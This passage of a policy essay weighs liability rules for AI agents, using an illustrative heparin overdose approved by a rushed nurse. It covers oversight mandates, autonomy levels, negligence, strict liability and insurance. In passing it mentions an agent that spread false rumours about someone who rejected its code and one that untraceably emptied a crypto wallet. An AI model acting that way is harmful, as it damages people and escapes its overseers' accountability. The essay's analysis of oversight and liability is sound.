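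These tests make it harder for a company to give conflicting accounts of the same review. If the hospital tells a data-protection regulator that Erin was meaningfully involved, it should be able to show that she had the time and information to disagree. If it can't, its argument that she should have caught the error is also weaker. However, these laws aim to protect people from automated decisions, and a review that passes the tests can still miss a wrong dose.

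Ben Green objects to rules like these on more basic grounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies give a false sense of security, which helps agencies adopt flawed systems and helps both vendors and agencies avoid accountability. For example, a hospital that wouldn't let an agent change heparin doses by itself might feel comfortable using one if a nurse approves each change.

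This objection may be stronger for AI agents. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring might not work for AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* points out that agentic systems set their own intermediate objectives, so much of the judgment has already happened by the time anyone reviews the final result.

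Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run without human review. Defenders of the AI Act could adopt the evidence requirement and keep human review. For the heparin agent, the hospital could gather that evidence by planting wrong doses in a simulated queue before any patient was at risk. If the nurses caught few of them, the hospital would have to redesign the review or do without the agent.

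### Liability that follows autonomy

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, would extend the same principle to AI agents by sorting them into five levels. The levels depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, who controls when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can access.

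| Level | How the agent works | Who would bear liability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks, with substantial oversight by the user | Mostly the user |
| 3–4 | More advanced decisions of its own | Increasingly the developer and the companies that integrate the agent into other systems |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human intervention | The developer and provider bear more of it |

The brief's approach would let everyone know roughly what they are liable for before anything goes wrong. It would also give developers a reason to build approval steps, activity logs and emergency stops, because these give users more control. But a developer could add an approval button mainly to keep its agent at a low autonomy level. The heparin agent works out the dose by itself, yet if Erin's click counted as substantial oversight, the "user" would still be liable. The brief also sorts everyone into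 developers and users, so it does little to separate a nurse's responsibility from that of the hospital that set her workload.

Interface's partial answer is that when an agent hands a decision back, responsibility returns to the user only if the user is "able (and required) to intervene". Erin was required to intervene but hardly able to, with 30 seconds to act and no weight shown on the screen. Somebody other than the developer would need to assign the level after testing how the agent works in practice, much as British regulators will authorise self-driving cars.

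People may also treat an agent's autonomy as an excuse. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper which argues that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A hospital that lets an agent run at level 5 has still chosen to do so, and its liability shouldn't disappear just because the developer's has grown.

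Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard propose sorting agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns or controls them. They take the idea from medieval English law, which had different rules for dogs, foxes and wolves. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock describes four types:

- A **Pomeranian** has a clear owner and can do little harm, like the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong advice.
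- A **pit bull** has a clear owner but is dangerous, like an AI system used by the military.
- A **fox** has no clear owner but is not very dangerous. Weinstock's example is an agent that spread false rumours about a person who had rejected its code.
- A **wolf** is dangerous and has no clear owner, like an agent that empties somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and can't be traced to anyone.

In the dog-owner analogy, the heparin agent is the pit bull. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) gives the similar example of a system that helps decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first, for which the hospital and the manufacturer can be held liable. The analogy correctly focuses on the owner rather than Erin, who is more like an employee told to hold the leash. But a dog usually has one owner, whereas the heparin agent has a developer that trained it and a hospital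 that uses it, so a court can't decide how to divide the loss between them by asking who owns the agent.

The older law of dog bites offers some help. Nichols had already compared AI with dogs and the rules on liability for them in a note for the *William & Mary Business Law Review*. In many places, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is liable when it bites, even if the owner tried carefully to restrain it. By analogy, a hospital that kept using the agent after learning that it confused pounds with kilograms would be liable for the next overdose. The developer would fare worse than the hospital under this rule, because it can see failures at every hospital that reports them and would usually learn of the danger first.

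Agents with no identifiable deployer matter less for the defence that the human should have caught the error, because a supervised agent normally has one. For agents that don't, Weinstock suggests rules such as letting a bank's website refuse any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, an "A-corp", which AI systems would run but humans would own. It could hold property and appear in court, so an injured person could sue it.

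### Liability for whoever can best prevent the harm

The American legal scholar and judge Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Suppose 500 hospitals use the heparin agent. A rule that holds back any dose based on a sudden change in recorded weight costs the developer $300,000 to build and test, or $600 per hospital. Erin would need another 90 seconds per request to check the weights herself. Over 240 requests, that is six hours a shift, or $300 at $50 an hour. Within three shifts, her checks would cost more than her hospital's share of the software rule, and fatigue could make them less reliable.

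The cheapest precaution is easy to identify after an accident, when everyone knows about the mix-up between pounds and kilograms. Beforehand, the developer faced a long list of possible errors, and preventing all of them might have been very expensive. In later work, Calabresi therefore asked who could best compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them, and act on that comparison. This is usually the developer for errors that recur across many hospitals, but it may be the hospital when an error comes from its own unusual way of recording weights. It will seldom be a nurse who sees one request at a time and can't change the software.

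Htin uses Calabresi's idea to support three duties within the law of negligence. The first falls on deployers, who must design the review around what people can do. Htin would require them to use established methods for fitting machines to people, to show reviewers when a system is uncertain, and sometimes to slow the process deliberately. For instance, the hospital could have nurses enter the patient's weight before they see the proposed dose, so that the system could compare the two figures. Under this duty, the hospital would almost certainly have been negligent in Erin's case.

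The second duty requires developers to show that their system is robust. If the system causes harm that nobody can explain, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Texas's AI law already protects companies that comply with this framework. The third duty, which deployers and developers share, is to monitor the system in use. Deployers would report serious failures and near-misses to a central database, and developers would have to correct known faults.

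The last duty is perhaps the most useful for the heparin agent. If a nurse at another hospital had caught and reported the same confusion a month earlier, the developer could have fixed the agent everywhere. Htin would then reject ignorance of the database as an excuse.

The second duty has an important weakness, because a developer might keep excellent records of its risk management and still never test the agent with weights in pounds. Htin would count following any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, so the paperwork could protect the developer more than the patient. Courts could limit this by asking whether the developer had tested for the kind of error that occurred. The presumption also covers only unexplained harm, and investigators could easily explain this overdose.

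Strict liability avoids this dispute, because the developer would pay for harm its agent caused even if it had followed every standard. The developer could spread that cost across its customers, and would have a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator had thought of. If errors by the heparin agent caused $5 million of harm a year across 500 hospitals, the cost would average $10,000 a year per hospital. Without strict liability, patients would bear whatever part of the $5 million they couldn't trace to somebody's carelessness.

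Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation, especially by open-source developers who can't control how other people use their work. Htin also considers it a poor fit for systems that keep changing after release. These objections are stronger against a rule that covers every misuse than against one limited to defects, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

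Making the developer always pay could also make a hospital careless. The hospital could double Erin's queue to save money and leave the developer to pay for the extra errors. The law can reduce this problem by letting the developer recover part of the payment from a hospital whose review was unreasonable.

The United States may move some way towards developer liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The patient is a third party, and nobody intended the overdose. But the company that developed the underlying model might not be the one that turned it into a hospital agent, and it could argue that the action became Erin's when she approved it. Unless the final text deals with human approval, the company could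 still use the defence by disputing whose action it was. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it.

### Insurance and compensation without fault

The rules so far could leave the patient waiting years for compensation while lawyers argue over the hospital's queue and the developer's tests. Interface suggests copying Britain's rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim first. The patient wouldn't need to know whether the mistake came from the model, the hospital's records or the nurse.

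Insurance can also encourage safer design, because a company has a financial reason to adopt a safety measure that costs less than the discount it earns on the premium. If the rule about sudden weight changes reduces a premium from $100,000 to $90,000, it is worth up to $10,000 a year to the company. Htin reasons that a company will adopt a measure if it costs less than the premium, but strictly the cost should be compared with the discount. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they may notice a pattern of failures that one company would miss or hide.

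Insurers can set such discounts only if they have enough data, and they may prefer not to cover the risk at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A legal requirement to carry insurance would protect patients from gaps in cover, but it could keep small developers out of the market if few insurers offered it.

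A public no-fault scheme goes further, because it can pay even when nobody is legally responsible. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation when the scheme covers their injuries. Since 2005, patients injured by medical treatment haven't needed to show that anyone made an error. Such a scheme would suit cases like this one and make it safer for Erin to tell investigators that she had approved the dose without opening the chart.

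The main objection to a no-fault fund is that it can pay for the same error repeatedly without anyone fixing it. The United States finances its no-fault fund for vaccine injuries with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, and the rate doesn't depend on the manufacturer's safety record. A similar flat charge on every AI agent would give the developer of a dangerous one no financial reason to improve it. The fund could instead charge more for agents that cause more claims, or recover its payments from companies that ignored a known fault. Recovering payments would bring back some of the legal argument, but only after the patient has been paid.

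### The heparin overdose under each rule

The table assumes that Erin is the hospital's employee and that the case would otherwise follow ordinary American negligence law.

| Rule | Who pays the patient | Who faces discipline or a penalty | Who gains a reason to fix the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Erin | The hospital, as her employer, and the developer if it was careless | Erin | Nobody gains a new one |
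| Name an executive | The same | The executive, if they ignored the workload | The hospital |
| Require real review | The same, since these rules don't divide compensation | The hospital or the developer, through fines | Both companies |
| Shift liability with autonomy | The hospital at a low level, increasingly the developer at a high one | Nobody, under this rule alone | Whichever company the level makes liable |
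| Htin's duties | The hospital and the developer, if each broke its duty | Nobody, under this rule alone | Both companies |
| Strict liability for developers | The developer, which may recover part from the hospital | Nobody, under this rule alone | Mainly the developer |
| Insurance or a no-fault fund | The insurer or the fund | Nobody, as a condition of payment | Whoever pays more after a bad record |

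The hospital could still discipline Erin under any of these rules, because compensation and discipline are separate decisions. A developer might pay the full $800,000 while the hospital dismissed her and reported her to the nursing board. A fair disciplinary hearing would apply the feasibility test, which her review fails because she had too little time. If she had been caring for this patient all day and knew he was of ordinary size, the hospital could reasonably ask why the rate didn't worry her. That might justify retraining her, but it wouldn't explain why the request didn't show his weight.

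The rules also work better together. An insurer could pay the patient within weeks, then claim against the developer for failing to test the agent and against the hospital for giving Erin more requests than she could properly check. Both would then have a financial reason to act. The developer could add the check on sudden weight changes, and the hospital could show the weight on the screen and send nurses only the changes large enough to be dangerous. If Erin then had 20 requests in a shift instead of 240, she could spend six minutes on each in the same two hours.
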